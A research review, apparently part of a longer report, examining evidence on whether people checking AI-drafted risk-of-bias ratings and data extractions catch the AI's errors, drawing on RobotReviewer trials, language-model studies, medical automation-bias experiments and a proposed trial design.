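Reviewers accept some AI appraisals that they should correct. In a study published in November 2026, two clinicians checked a language model's ratings, and each failed to correct more than half of the wrong ones. The study didn't measure how many of the same mistakes the clinicians would have made without seeing the model's ratings, so we don't know what share of those errors the ratings caused. The other direct evidence comes mostly from research on RobotReviewer, an older classifier, and from a survey on trust in AI-written literature reviews.

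### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

The volunteers in the experiment by Soboczenski and colleagues left 91% of RobotReviewer's ratings unchanged. Whether they should have changed more depends on how many of the ratings were right.

An acceptance rate alone does not show how many wrong ratings reviewers accepted. Suppose a program produces 100 ratings and reviewers accept 91 of them. If 80 of the 100 were right, the reviewers accepted at least 11 wrong ones. If 91 were right, they may have accepted exactly those and caught all nine errors, or they may have rejected nine right ratings and accepted all nine wrong ones.

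Soboczenski and colleagues can't tell whether volunteers accepted ratings they should have corrected, because they judged RobotReviewer's suggestions only against each volunteer's final answers. A wrong rating that a volunteer accepted counted in the software's favour.

The experiment collected most of the data needed for a better answer. Each volunteer appraised four articles, two with suggestions and two from a blank form, and the software randomly chose which articles came with suggestions. All 52 articles in the pool came from Cochrane reviews, so they had published ratings. With 164 appraisals in total, many articles probably had both assisted and unassisted readers. Soboczenski and colleagues used the unassisted appraisals only to compare times, but they put their datasets online, so someone may still be able to compare the ratings. However, RobotReviewer was trained on Cochrane ratings.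 If some of the 52 articles were also in its training data, its suggestions for them would be unusually good, and the high acceptance rate might be justified.

Soboczenski and colleagues considered whether people were accepting suggestions uncritically, a concern that colleagues and several volunteers had raised. One volunteer liked the suggested text "so long as it doesn't make people lazy". They argue that the volunteers were engaged, since an article with suggestions still took more than 12 minutes on average and volunteers edited over a third of the highlights. This is reasonable evidence against the crudest over-reliance, clicking "accept" without reading. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, which can affect even someone who reads the whole article.

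The time saving is also hard to interpret. Volunteers averaged 755 seconds per article with suggestions and 824 without, a difference of only 8%. The 25% saving that Soboczenski and colleagues report (confidence interval 8% to 38%) comes from a statistical model that allows for some people being faster than others and gives less weight to a few very long sessions. Timing alone can't show whether reviewers saved time by checking less or by not having to search for the sentence about blinding.

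Acceptance can also be much lower. In early 2024, two experts used ROBOTO2 to appraise 276 trials, with GPT-3.5 drafting answers to the signalling questions. They kept 57.6% of the draft answers and replaced the rest. Chintalapati and colleagues report that the experts replaced about half of the answers on randomisation and on selective reporting, but about a third of those on missing data. The software alone would have rated 101 of the trials high risk, while the experts rated 47 high risk.

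So people often overrule drafts, at least when the model is weak. But neither the 57.6% nor the 91% measures how well people checked the drafts. Chintalapati and colleagues had no separate, unassisted ratings of those 276 trials, so they couldn't tell whether the answers the experts kept were right.

### What would count as over-reliance

A useful measure has to do two things. It has to look only at the cases where the draft was wrong, and it has to subtract the errors that people would have made anyway:

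effect of wrong advice = (share of ratings wrong after a wrong draft) − (share wrong with no draft)

Both shares must refer to the same questions about the same studies. Otherwise the comparison is unfair, because models may be wrong most often on hard questions, which unaided people also get wrong.

Here is an invented example with 100 ratings, of which the draft gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Correct final ratings where the draft is right (80) | Correct final ratings where the draft is wrong (20) | Total correct |
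|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with no draft | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Reviewers who see the draft | 79 | 11 | 90 |

Without a draft, reviewers get 4 of the 20 difficult ratings wrong (20%). After seeing a wrong draft, they get 9 wrong (45%), so the wrong advice raises their error rate by 25 percentage points. On the other 80 ratings, the draft prevents five errors, so total accuracy is the same with and without it. Someone who looked only at total accuracy would conclude that the draft made no difference.

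The measure also separates errors caused by the AI draft from errors that reviewers would have made anyway. Of the nine errors that reviewers made after a wrong draft, about four were of the second kind. A better interface might prevent the other five, but preventing these four would take better training or clearer guidance on the appraisal tool.

### RobotReviewer in working reviews

The strongest design so far is a randomised trial run inside Covidence, an online platform that review teams use for screening and appraisal. Arno, Elliott and colleagues described an early plan in *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*, in which some studies would have one assisted reviewer and others none. In the actual trial, every study had one reviewer with a form that RobotReviewer had filled in and another with a blank form, assigned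 at random. The results appeared in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022). Fifteen teams joined and seven finished, contributing 145 studies.

The assisted reviewers' assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time and the unassisted reviewers' 90.2%, a difference of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 9.3 points worse with assistance to 6.5 points better). This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the trialists concluded that assistance was non-inferior. If they applied the usual rule, that the whole interval must lie inside the margin, their margin allowed a loss of at least 9.3 points. A review team might not accept a loss of that size, which would mean about one extra inaccurate assessment in every 11.

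The trial did not confirm the time saving either. RobotReviewer saved an estimated 1.4 minutes per assessment, but the interval ranged from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost. The trialists attribute this to the small number of usable reviews and wide variation in how people used the software.

This trial is still the best evidence that a prefilled form doesn't seriously harm appraisals, because it took place in real reviews and had the unassisted comparison that most other studies lack. But its headline figures are totals, which can be equal even when wrong advice has a large effect, as in the table above. The suggestions may also have influenced the standard used to judge the ratings. In a live review, the natural standard is the rating on which the two reviewers finally agree. If the trial used that standard, one of the two people who set it for each study had started from RobotReviewer's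 suggestions, so any influence on that person's rating would have shifted the standard too.

A smaller study at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health shows the same problem more clearly. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) followed six reviewers on two projects as they appraised 26 trials in four domains of the older Cochrane tool. Half had less than two years' experience of evidence synthesis and half had ten or more. The reviewers accepted 133 of 160 ratings from RobotReviewer (83%) and 130 of 160 from their colleagues (81%). Jardim and colleagues conclude from this that RobotReviewer was as accurate as any individual researcher.

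That conclusion is stronger than the study can support. The team had wanted a fully manual arm, but neither project leader was interested in one, so every appraisal had machine input. The team also told reviewers to read RobotReviewer's ratings. A reviewer whose rating matched the machine's may have reached it independently or followed the suggestion. The same applies to the consensus ratings, which the team treated as the gold standard, because both people who wrote them had read the suggestions.

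The 83% and the 81% are also less comparable than they look. The 83% comes from comparing RobotReviewer's rating with one reviewer's rating before any discussion, and the 81% from comparing that reviewer's rating with the consensus she later helped to reach. The reviewers used three categories, while RobotReviewer used two. If a reviewer wrote "unclear" and the pair settled on "high", that counted as a correction, but a machine rating of "high/unclear" would have matched either rating. Jardim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference made human ratings more likely to be corrected.

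Seven cases bear more directly on over-reliance, because a reviewer accepted RobotReviewer's rating and the pair then chose a different one. Individual reviewers accepted 133 of the 160 ratings, and the consensus kept 126 of those. Some of the seven changes may only have been between "unclear" and "high". But a reviewer working alone would have left all seven ratings as they were, which modestly supports having a second reviewer.

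In 8 of the 160 comparisons, RobotReviewer's rating was "low" but the final consensus was "unclear" (seven times) or "high" (once), so the reviewers did overturn some lenient ratings. The data don't show how many they missed, because a missed one looks the same as a correct "low" rating.

Newer and veteran reviewers both made a median of one correction to RobotReviewer per trial. However, with only six people and 40 sets of ratings, the study could have detected only a very large difference between the groups. It also did not assess whether the corrections were right, so the equal counts could hide a difference in accuracy.

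Of the 27 corrections to RobotReviewer, 13 concerned the blinding of outcome assessors. The less experienced pair of reviewers said they often disagreed in this domain, both with each other and with the software, particularly about outcomes taken from registries. They said that disagreeing with RobotReviewer may have led them to discuss the domain more thoroughly, so a wrong suggestion can sometimes improve an appraisal.

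### Two clinicians check a language model

Unlike RobotReviewer, a language model writes reasons for its ratings, which might help a checker see a mistake or might lead the checker to accept it. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how this affects checkers, because it had a standard that people set without the model.

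TRoB-1 is a version of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, trained further on 4,321 ratings from published reviews to apply the older Cochrane tool. The test used 24 trials published in 2025, which gave 161 ratings across six domains. Two reviewers with more than ten years' experience of teaching evidence-based medicine rated everything independently and resolved their disagreements, with help from a senior expert where needed. Their consensus was the reference standard.

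Two clinicians, who had no part in setting that standard and couldn't see it, then worked through the same 161 items with the model. For each item, the clinician selected the relevant passage in the trial report, and the model returned a rating, a supporting quotation and a short explanation. The clinicians' instructions were to check all of these against the source and the tool's criteria, correct any errors and take responsibility for the final rating. They sometimes chose different passages, so the model's drafts differed slightly between them.

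| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ratings that were right | 119 | 118 |
| Draft ratings that were wrong | 42 | 43 |
| Wrong ratings that the clinician put right | 13 | 18 |
| Wrong ratings still wrong after checking | 29 (69%) | 25 (58%) |
| Right ratings that the clinician spoiled | 0 | 0 |

Both clinicians missed more of the AI's errors than they corrected, but checking helped and did no harm, as Li and colleagues stress. Accuracy rose from about 74% to 82% for one clinician and from 73% to 84% for the other. Neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one, so there was no sign of under-reliance.

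These results also show that an acceptance rate alone is not very informative. If the 13 and 18 successful corrections were the only changes the clinicians made, they accepted 92% and 89% of the drafts. These rates are close to the 91% in Soboczenski and colleagues' experiment, but the clinicians left dozens of errors uncorrected.

The clinicians were better at correcting the errors that matter most. The model rated a high-risk item as low risk three times across the two clinicians, and they corrected all three. When every wrong draft on a high-risk item is counted, including those the model rated "unclear", clinician 1 corrected 5 of 12 and clinician 2 corrected 7 of 11. Of the other wrong drafts, they corrected only 8 of 30 and 11 of 32, respectively. Both clinicians ended up rating as low risk some items that the experts had called unclear, which makes the evidence look better than it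 is. A plausible reason is that a flaw in the report is easier to notice than a missing detail.

The software automatically checked that each quotation appeared in the passage the clinician had selected, and made the model try again if it didn't. The missed errors were therefore of the kind described earlier, in which a real quotation accompanies a wrong judgement. Clinician 1 spent only about 19 seconds checking each draft (52 minutes for all 161), but had already spent five and a half hours finding the passages and so had probably read the key sentences before the drafts appeared.

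This may be over-reliance, but the study has no unaided arm, so it can't show how the clinicians would have rated on their own. There are good reasons to think they would have made many of the same mistakes. They agreed with each other on only 77% of final ratings, while the two expert reviewers agreed on 93% before any discussion, so the clinicians may have been less practised at this. The experts could also consult protocols and registry entries, and if a rating depended on one of those, a clinician working from a passage in the article had little chance of correcting it. A badly chosen passage could also have misled both the clinician and the model.

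However, the model chose a rating first and then wrote an explanation to support it. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation and say it may have influenced the clinicians. They suggest that future studies compare AI-assisted appraisals with blinded human-only ones.

An earlier study of ChatGPT and Claude, published by Honghao Lai and colleagues in 2024, had more encouraging results. Applied Clinical Trials reported the researchers' conclusion that they could "identify and correct nearly all errors" by reading the models' reasons and comparing several assessments from different models. Li and colleagues' clinicians saw only one draft from one model, so they had no second assessment to compare it with. That is probably closer to how a busy team would work, and it may explain some of the difference in results, though the two studies also used different models and different checkers.

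### What people say about trusting the software

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 people who had tried CoSLR, a system in which language models help to plan a literature review, analyse the papers and write the report. It pauses at certain points until the user approves its output. After using it for about 15 minutes, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they would trust its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3 and 19 chose 1 or 2.

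Islam and colleagues take this to mean that a third of users are willing to let unverified text stand. That goes a little beyond the question, which was about trust rather than behavior. Someone can trust a summary and still check it because a protocol requires two reviewers. Most participants were students and researchers in software engineering, some had perhaps never done a systematic review, and none appraised a clinical trial in the study. The result gives reason to suspect that an approval button doesn't guarantee a check, but it can't be used to estimate how often health reviewers skip the check.

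Survey participants who reported more trust in CoSLR also expected it to save them more time (a rank correlation of 0.30). Nobody had completed a review with it, so the expected savings were guesses, and Islam and colleagues think both answers partly reflect a general attitude to AI. Among participants who described themselves as researchers, 30% gave a high trust rating, compared with 43.5% of the others, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

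The Norwegian reviewers, by contrast, were wary of relying on the software. After they had finished, Jardim and colleagues showed them that RobotReviewer's ratings had needed no more correction than those of their fellow reviewers. They said little about this result, and most still wanted two people to appraise each trial, though they were happy to use RobotReviewer as an addition. One reviewer said that when RobotReviewer was wrong "it was really off", and several others agreed. The data suggested otherwise, since reviewers had overturned most or all of a colleague's ratings for several trials but had never done so with RobotReviewer's.

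This could be a kind of under-reliance, in which people judge a program's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's. Jardim and colleagues partly take this view and describe the reviewers as ambivalent about automation. But the reviewers also had a sensible reason for their preference. They valued the discussion between two people and didn't want to lose it. The study also had no manual arm, so they were right not to treat its result as proof that the software could replace one of them.

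Reviewers may have sounded more positive about the software than they felt. The researchers who ran the discussions were colleagues whose job was to promote machine learning at the institute, and the paper acknowledges that participants may have held back criticism to be polite. Newer reviewers liked the highlighted text because it showed them where to look, while several experienced reviewers found it distracting. But the two groups corrected RobotReviewer about equally often, so their opinions of the software were a poor guide to how they used it.

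### A trial that would answer the question

None of these studies reports both quantities in the formula. Li and colleagues come closest to reporting the share of ratings that are wrong after a wrong draft, but they have no figure for the same people working without a draft. The Covidence trial included people working without drafts, but its main results don't separate right suggestions from wrong ones.

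The direct way to get both is to put known mistakes into some of the drafts and see who catches them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes medical imaging research that did this with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Searches of PubMed and arXiv up to December 2026 found no trial that did it with language-model appraisals shown to systematic reviewers.

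Such a trial would start with a set of study reports and a reference standard from experts who had seen no AI output. Experts often disagree about RoB 2 ratings, so the organisers would keep only the items where the documents settle the answer. They would give participants the same documents, including protocols, so that a careful reader could correct every planted mistake. Without these documents, participants might miss a mistake because they lacked information, not because they relied too much on the AI.

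Each reviewer would then appraise some reports from a blank form and others with a draft. Most of the drafts would be right and some would contain an error. Each reviewer would get a randomly chosen version of each report, and across the whole group every item would appear blank, with a right draft and with a wrong one. Comparing answers on the same item would prevent differences in difficulty from skewing the results, since models may go wrong on the hardest items.

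The planted errors should resemble those that models make. A draft could cite identical tablets as proof of concealed allocation, quote a sentence about sealed envelopes that isn't in the trial report, or leave out dropouts that appear only in the flow diagram. Some errors should make the appraisal too strict and others too lenient, since reviewers may catch one kind more easily than the other. The drafts should also come from a model in current use, because reviewers could check less when drafts are more fluent and accurate.

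The proportion of wrong drafts also matters. If half of them contained glaring mistakes, reviewers would soon become suspicious and check everything, and the trial would overstate how well they catch errors in ordinary practice. A rate close to the model's real error rate is more realistic, but the trial would then need more ratings to include enough wrong ones.

A trial could be of manageable size. If reviewers get 20% of ratings wrong unaided and 35% wrong after seeing a wrong draft rating, the standard sample-size formula gives about 135 ratings in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forty reviewers who each appraised six reports with drafts, in four domains, would produce 960 assisted ratings. If one draft rating in five were wrong, 192 of these would follow wrong advice, which allows somewhat for the similarity between ratings by the same person. Having each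 reviewer appraise two more reports from a blank form would add 320 unaided ratings. At the pace of Soboczenski and colleagues' volunteers, each reviewer would finish in under two hours, although RoB 2 takes longer than the four yes-or-no ratings those volunteers made.

The main outcome would be the difference in the formula. The organisers should report the benefit of correct drafts separately, so that an average doesn't hide it. They could also record whether reviewers opened the study report before accepting a draft, to help distinguish those who never looked from those who looked and were persuaded. They could then pair the reviewers and let them reach a consensus. In some pairs both reviewers would have seen the same wrong draft, and in others only one would have. The difference between the two kinds of pair would show how much protection is lost when both reviewers start from the same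 text.

A two-hour session can't reproduce the hundredth appraisal of a long project, when a reviewer's attention has slipped after a run of good drafts. Participants would also know that they were in a study, even if nobody told them how many errors to expect. Both differences would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect in daily work. The measured effect could also be larger, because nothing in a trial depends on the ratings and people may take more care when their names will be on the published review.

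An easier first step would be for clinicians of similar experience to rate the same 161 items from a blank form. Li and colleagues already have the 24 trials, an independent standard and a record of which drafts were wrong, so they could count how many of the 42 or 43 items with wrong drafts these clinicians also got wrong. Counts near 29 and 25 would mean the drafts did little harm, and counts nearer 10 would mean they caused most of the remaining errors.

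## What have experiments in medicine and other fields found about people checking AI advice?

Medicine has a kind of trial that evidence synthesis lacks, in which researchers plant known errors in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions if they wished. Half saw the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

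Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, including three without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

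Using the suggestions was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training didn't always stop them from being misled, but without an untrained group we can't tell whether it helped.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the other group got from right advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 80%, for example, good advice added about 5 points and flawed advice took away about 7. Some evidence of harm comes from *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education that describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below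 baseline.

Doctors may behave differently in the clinic. In the real-world trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it gives little indication of how often they caught a wrong one, since a few uncorrected errors would hardly change how the notes look overall.

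### What earlier reviews found

Researchers documented the problem in medicine long before chatbots. Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2012, mostly on software that advises clinicians about individual patients. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises them as concluding that excessive reliance on such advice may lead people to adopt wrong judgements. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, Goddard and colleagues also proposed measuring the bias by counting how often people change a right answer after seeing wrong advice. Such a change is hard to attribute to anything except the advice. But the measure requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and a reviewer who opens a prefilled form has usually not done so.

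Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, summarise Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review as finding that mental load makes automation bias worse, but that the bias also appears when people have only one task. Relieving reviewers of other tasks might therefore reduce the risk without removing it.

With newer AI tools, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Users tend to trust automated systems even when the errors are obvious, according to work cited in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a paper on how people judge chatbot answers. That work includes a recent review by Romeo and Conti.

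### Auditors and hospital staff who work with AI drafts

Auditing medical records is probably the work outside evidence synthesis that most resembles appraisal. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health*, McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) followed ten licensed therapists who audit first-appointment notes for Headway, an American network of mental-health providers. The therapists mark 13 items in each note as pass or fail, such as whether the clinician recorded a history of trauma. From August 2025, their screens also showed Claude Sonnet 4's answer to each item, with a short rationale citing text from the note.

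McLeod and colleagues compared 9,711 notes audited before the change with 2,677 audited after it. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but individual auditors' pass rates on particular items shifted by between −35% and +35%. The biggest shifts tended to be on items where auditors agreed with Claude more than 90% of the time. Auditors passed a larger share of notes on the items about trauma history and harm to self or others, and a smaller share on whether the treatment plan was evidence-based.

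Nobody adjudicated the notes in either period, so there are no right answers to compare these ratings with. Claude may have found passages that auditors used to overlook, since trauma history can be scattered across a note, or the auditors may have accepted its passes without looking. The two groups of notes also came from different months, and the notes or the auditors' instructions could have changed. Having Claude rate a sample of the earlier notes would have shown how often auditors agreed with it when they couldn't see its answers, but a blinded panel would still have to decide who was right.

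McLeod and colleagues also warn that if Headway judged Claude against the ratings of auditors who had begun to copy it, Claude would look better without having improved. Jardim and colleagues' gold standard for RobotReviewer had the same weakness.

Audit time fell slightly, from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes per note. The shorter time works out to about 37 seconds per item, including reading the note.

Few researchers have asked people how much they check AI output. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital early that year. The 56 who used AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly through ChatGPT, said they checked an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of them had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient.

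People who trusted the output more said they checked less of it (a rank correlation of −0.31). Those who had already come across a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among the rest. This may be because seeing an error makes people more careful or because careful people find more errors, and a single survey can't show which. The 70% is also self-reported, and staff might hesitate to admit in a hospital survey that they skip checks. Still, it could be a sensible use of time to skim a translated letter and read a drug list closely.

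### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) briefly summarizes earlier experiments, which found that AI explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. According to the paper, much depends on whether the explanation leads the checker to the evidence or replaces it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested a task close to data extraction for a systematic review. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers, all supposedly extracted by an AI from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group could read the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

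| What participants could see | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. Of every 100 answers, 30 were wrong. People with the AI explanation accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. Both totals include the right answers they accepted, so the difference of 5.7 is the number of wrong answers they accepted minus the number they rejected. Those two numbers add up to 30, so people accepted about 18 wrong answers and rejected about 12.

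Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people with explanations also accepted nearly every right answer. People shown the retrieved paragraphs accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they rejected about one right answer in six.

The danger for reviewers is probably smaller than the 60% suggests, because participants with explanations couldn't open the article and had no professional stake in the result. The instructions also told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, when its prompt actually asked it to justify the answer. However, explanations reduced accuracy most when answers listed or summarised several points, and risk-of-bias judgements are usually more like summaries than simple facts. Accuracy on simple facts, such as where a study took place, was similar in all three groups.

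Explanations seem to do less harm when people can open the evidence next to the AI's verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants used the wrong verdicts 39% of the time when an explanation justified the verdict, 32% when it described the system's uncertainty and 36% when there was no explanation, differences that could be due to chance.

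The explanations did lead people to check less. Of the participants without one, 83% opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Opening fewer documents didn't measurably hurt their decisions, perhaps because they could choose "do more research" whenever they had doubts, whereas a reviewer eventually has to settle on a rating.

Explanations had better results in a study of specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than the unaided group by 12.2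 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures only weakly support that. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it just gave a diagnosis, so radiologists who saw the reasoning were getting better advice. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. In an analysis limited to cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The reasoning may have helped mainly by improving GPT-4's answers.

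Radiologists did worse with the ranked lists of alternatives, accepting a wrong first choice in 63% of cases where the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% where it wasn't. Each format had only four to seven cases with a wrong first choice, and these weren't all the same across formats, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

### Looking for evidence that the AI is right

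Even people who open the source may look mainly for evidence that supports the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues studied this confirmation bias in two experiments with GPT-4. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Everyone could converse with the model, and half first had to read its arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

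In the second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online, some with a research plan written by GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

The same thing could happen in an appraisal. A reviewer who searches the PDF for the sentence about identical tablets will find it word for word and may feel reassured. To test the judgement itself, she would have to ask what a report with adequate concealment should contain and look for it. A trained reviewer may do this more readily than Recchia and colleagues' participants, who lacked expertise in the subjects they were judging.

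### Wording, time pressure and expertise

Confident wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o answer exam questions and state its confidence. When it used strong phrases such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% on average across five languages. They note that people rely less on hedged answers, and that in earlier experiments people relied most on plain statements with no marker of certainty.

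AI appraisals often express no uncertainty. RoB 2 allows the answer "probably yes" to its signalling questions, but a reviewer who reads only the proposed rating won't see those answers.

An answer can also sound well founded without giving the reader a source to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Of the answers that made a claim or recommendation a user could check, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address.

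Explicit warnings may work better than changes to the wording of the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with a numeric accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights were based on the averaged ratings of three other language models. The physicians who saw them may have checked the doubtful cases more carefully, or they may have relied on the light instead of ChatGPT.

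*Stuck on Suggestions* describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. A longer deadline therefore might not, by itself, lead people to check AI advice better.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The suggestions were ratings on a fixed scale, like risk-of-bias ratings, but the radiologists were interpreting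 images and had no text to search.

### What carries over to study appraisal

The direction of these results probably carries over to appraisal better than their size does. The experimenters planted clear errors, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. Appraisal has cases like that, but it also has many in which competent people differ, such as whether to assume that an experienced trials unit concealed its allocation. A reviewer who accepts a draft rating that a panel would not have given may simply hold a defensible view. None of these experiments has a good counterpart to such judgments.

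Reviewers have a large advantage because the evidence is usually in a document they already have. They can search for a doubtful quotation in seconds, whereas a physician who doubts a diagnosis may need another test, and a radiologist has to interpret an ambiguous image. Irons and colleagues' results suggest that access to the source matters a great deal, but only for people who use it.

This advantage is smaller when the draft says that something is absent. A reviewer can check a "yes" on concealment by finding and assessing one passage, but to check "no information" she has to establish that the answer appears nowhere in the article, its appendices or the protocol, which is nearly as much work as answering the question from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when verification is harder. If this is true of appraisers, they should be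 most likely to miss wrong claims that something is absent and problems that the draft leaves out. Nobody appears to have tested this on appraisers.

Reviewers have more time than the physicians in Pakistan did, but this advantage is mostly theoretical. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while a RoB 2 assessment takes half an hour or more. However, teams use AI drafts to shorten the assessment, and one of the clinicians in Li and colleagues' study spent about 19 seconds checking each rating after selecting the passage. If a team sets its deadline assuming these time savings, its reviewers will have less time to check than reviewers have now.

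A second reader is a stronger safeguard, provided that the two people work separately. In a flight-simulator experiment described in *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. Cochrane's two assessors are supposed to reach their ratings independently, unlike crew members, who share a cockpit and instruments. But two reviewers who start from the same AI draft are closer to the crew's situation. In the same experiment, participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had not.

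Appraisal is harder than the tasks in these experiments in other ways. Most participants judged between six and 50 cases in one sitting, and in several studies the AI advice was wrong in a third to a half of them. A large review can require thousands of domain ratings over several months. If the AI's drafts are mostly sound, the reviewer sees a much longer run of good suggestions than the ten that Dratsch and colleagues used to establish trust.

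The reviewer also gets very little feedback. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may learn of it when the treatment fails, and the Romanian staff who had met a serious error reported checking more. No later event reveals that a trial rated "low risk" should have been "high risk". The pooled result looks equally plausible either way, and even a later trial with a different result wouldn't show which domain she had misjudged. Disagreement with a colleague is often the only sign that her checking has slipped, and it won't arise if the colleague accepted the same draft.

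## Does a human checking an AI make more errors than humans working without one?

Checking an AI probably doesn't lead to more errors in data extraction, the step in which reviewers copy facts and numbers from each study report into a table. In the largest direct comparison, people who checked a language model's extractions ended up with slightly fewer errors than people who worked without one. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of appraisal in live reviews with a current model, and there are reasons to doubt that the extraction result applies to appraisal.

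The extraction result is the best argument for AI-assisted work. Checkers miss many of a model's errors, but people also make errors when they do the work themselves, and a review team has to choose between those two outcomes. If checkers never spoil a right answer, the errors they leave are:

errors left after checking = (share of drafts that are wrong) × (share of wrong drafts that the checker misses)

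A checker can rely on an AI far too much and still produce better data than she would have produced alone. Suppose a model gets 12% of items wrong and the checker misses three-quarters of those errors. The final data are then 9% wrong, which is still fewer errors than a human team that gets 11% wrong.

### The same data extracted twice

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches within six systematic reviews that were already under way, on topics from hospital infections to support for bereaved people. Reviewers extracted data from 63 studies both by the traditional method, without AI, and by having a person check a first extraction made by Claude. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest from 2024.

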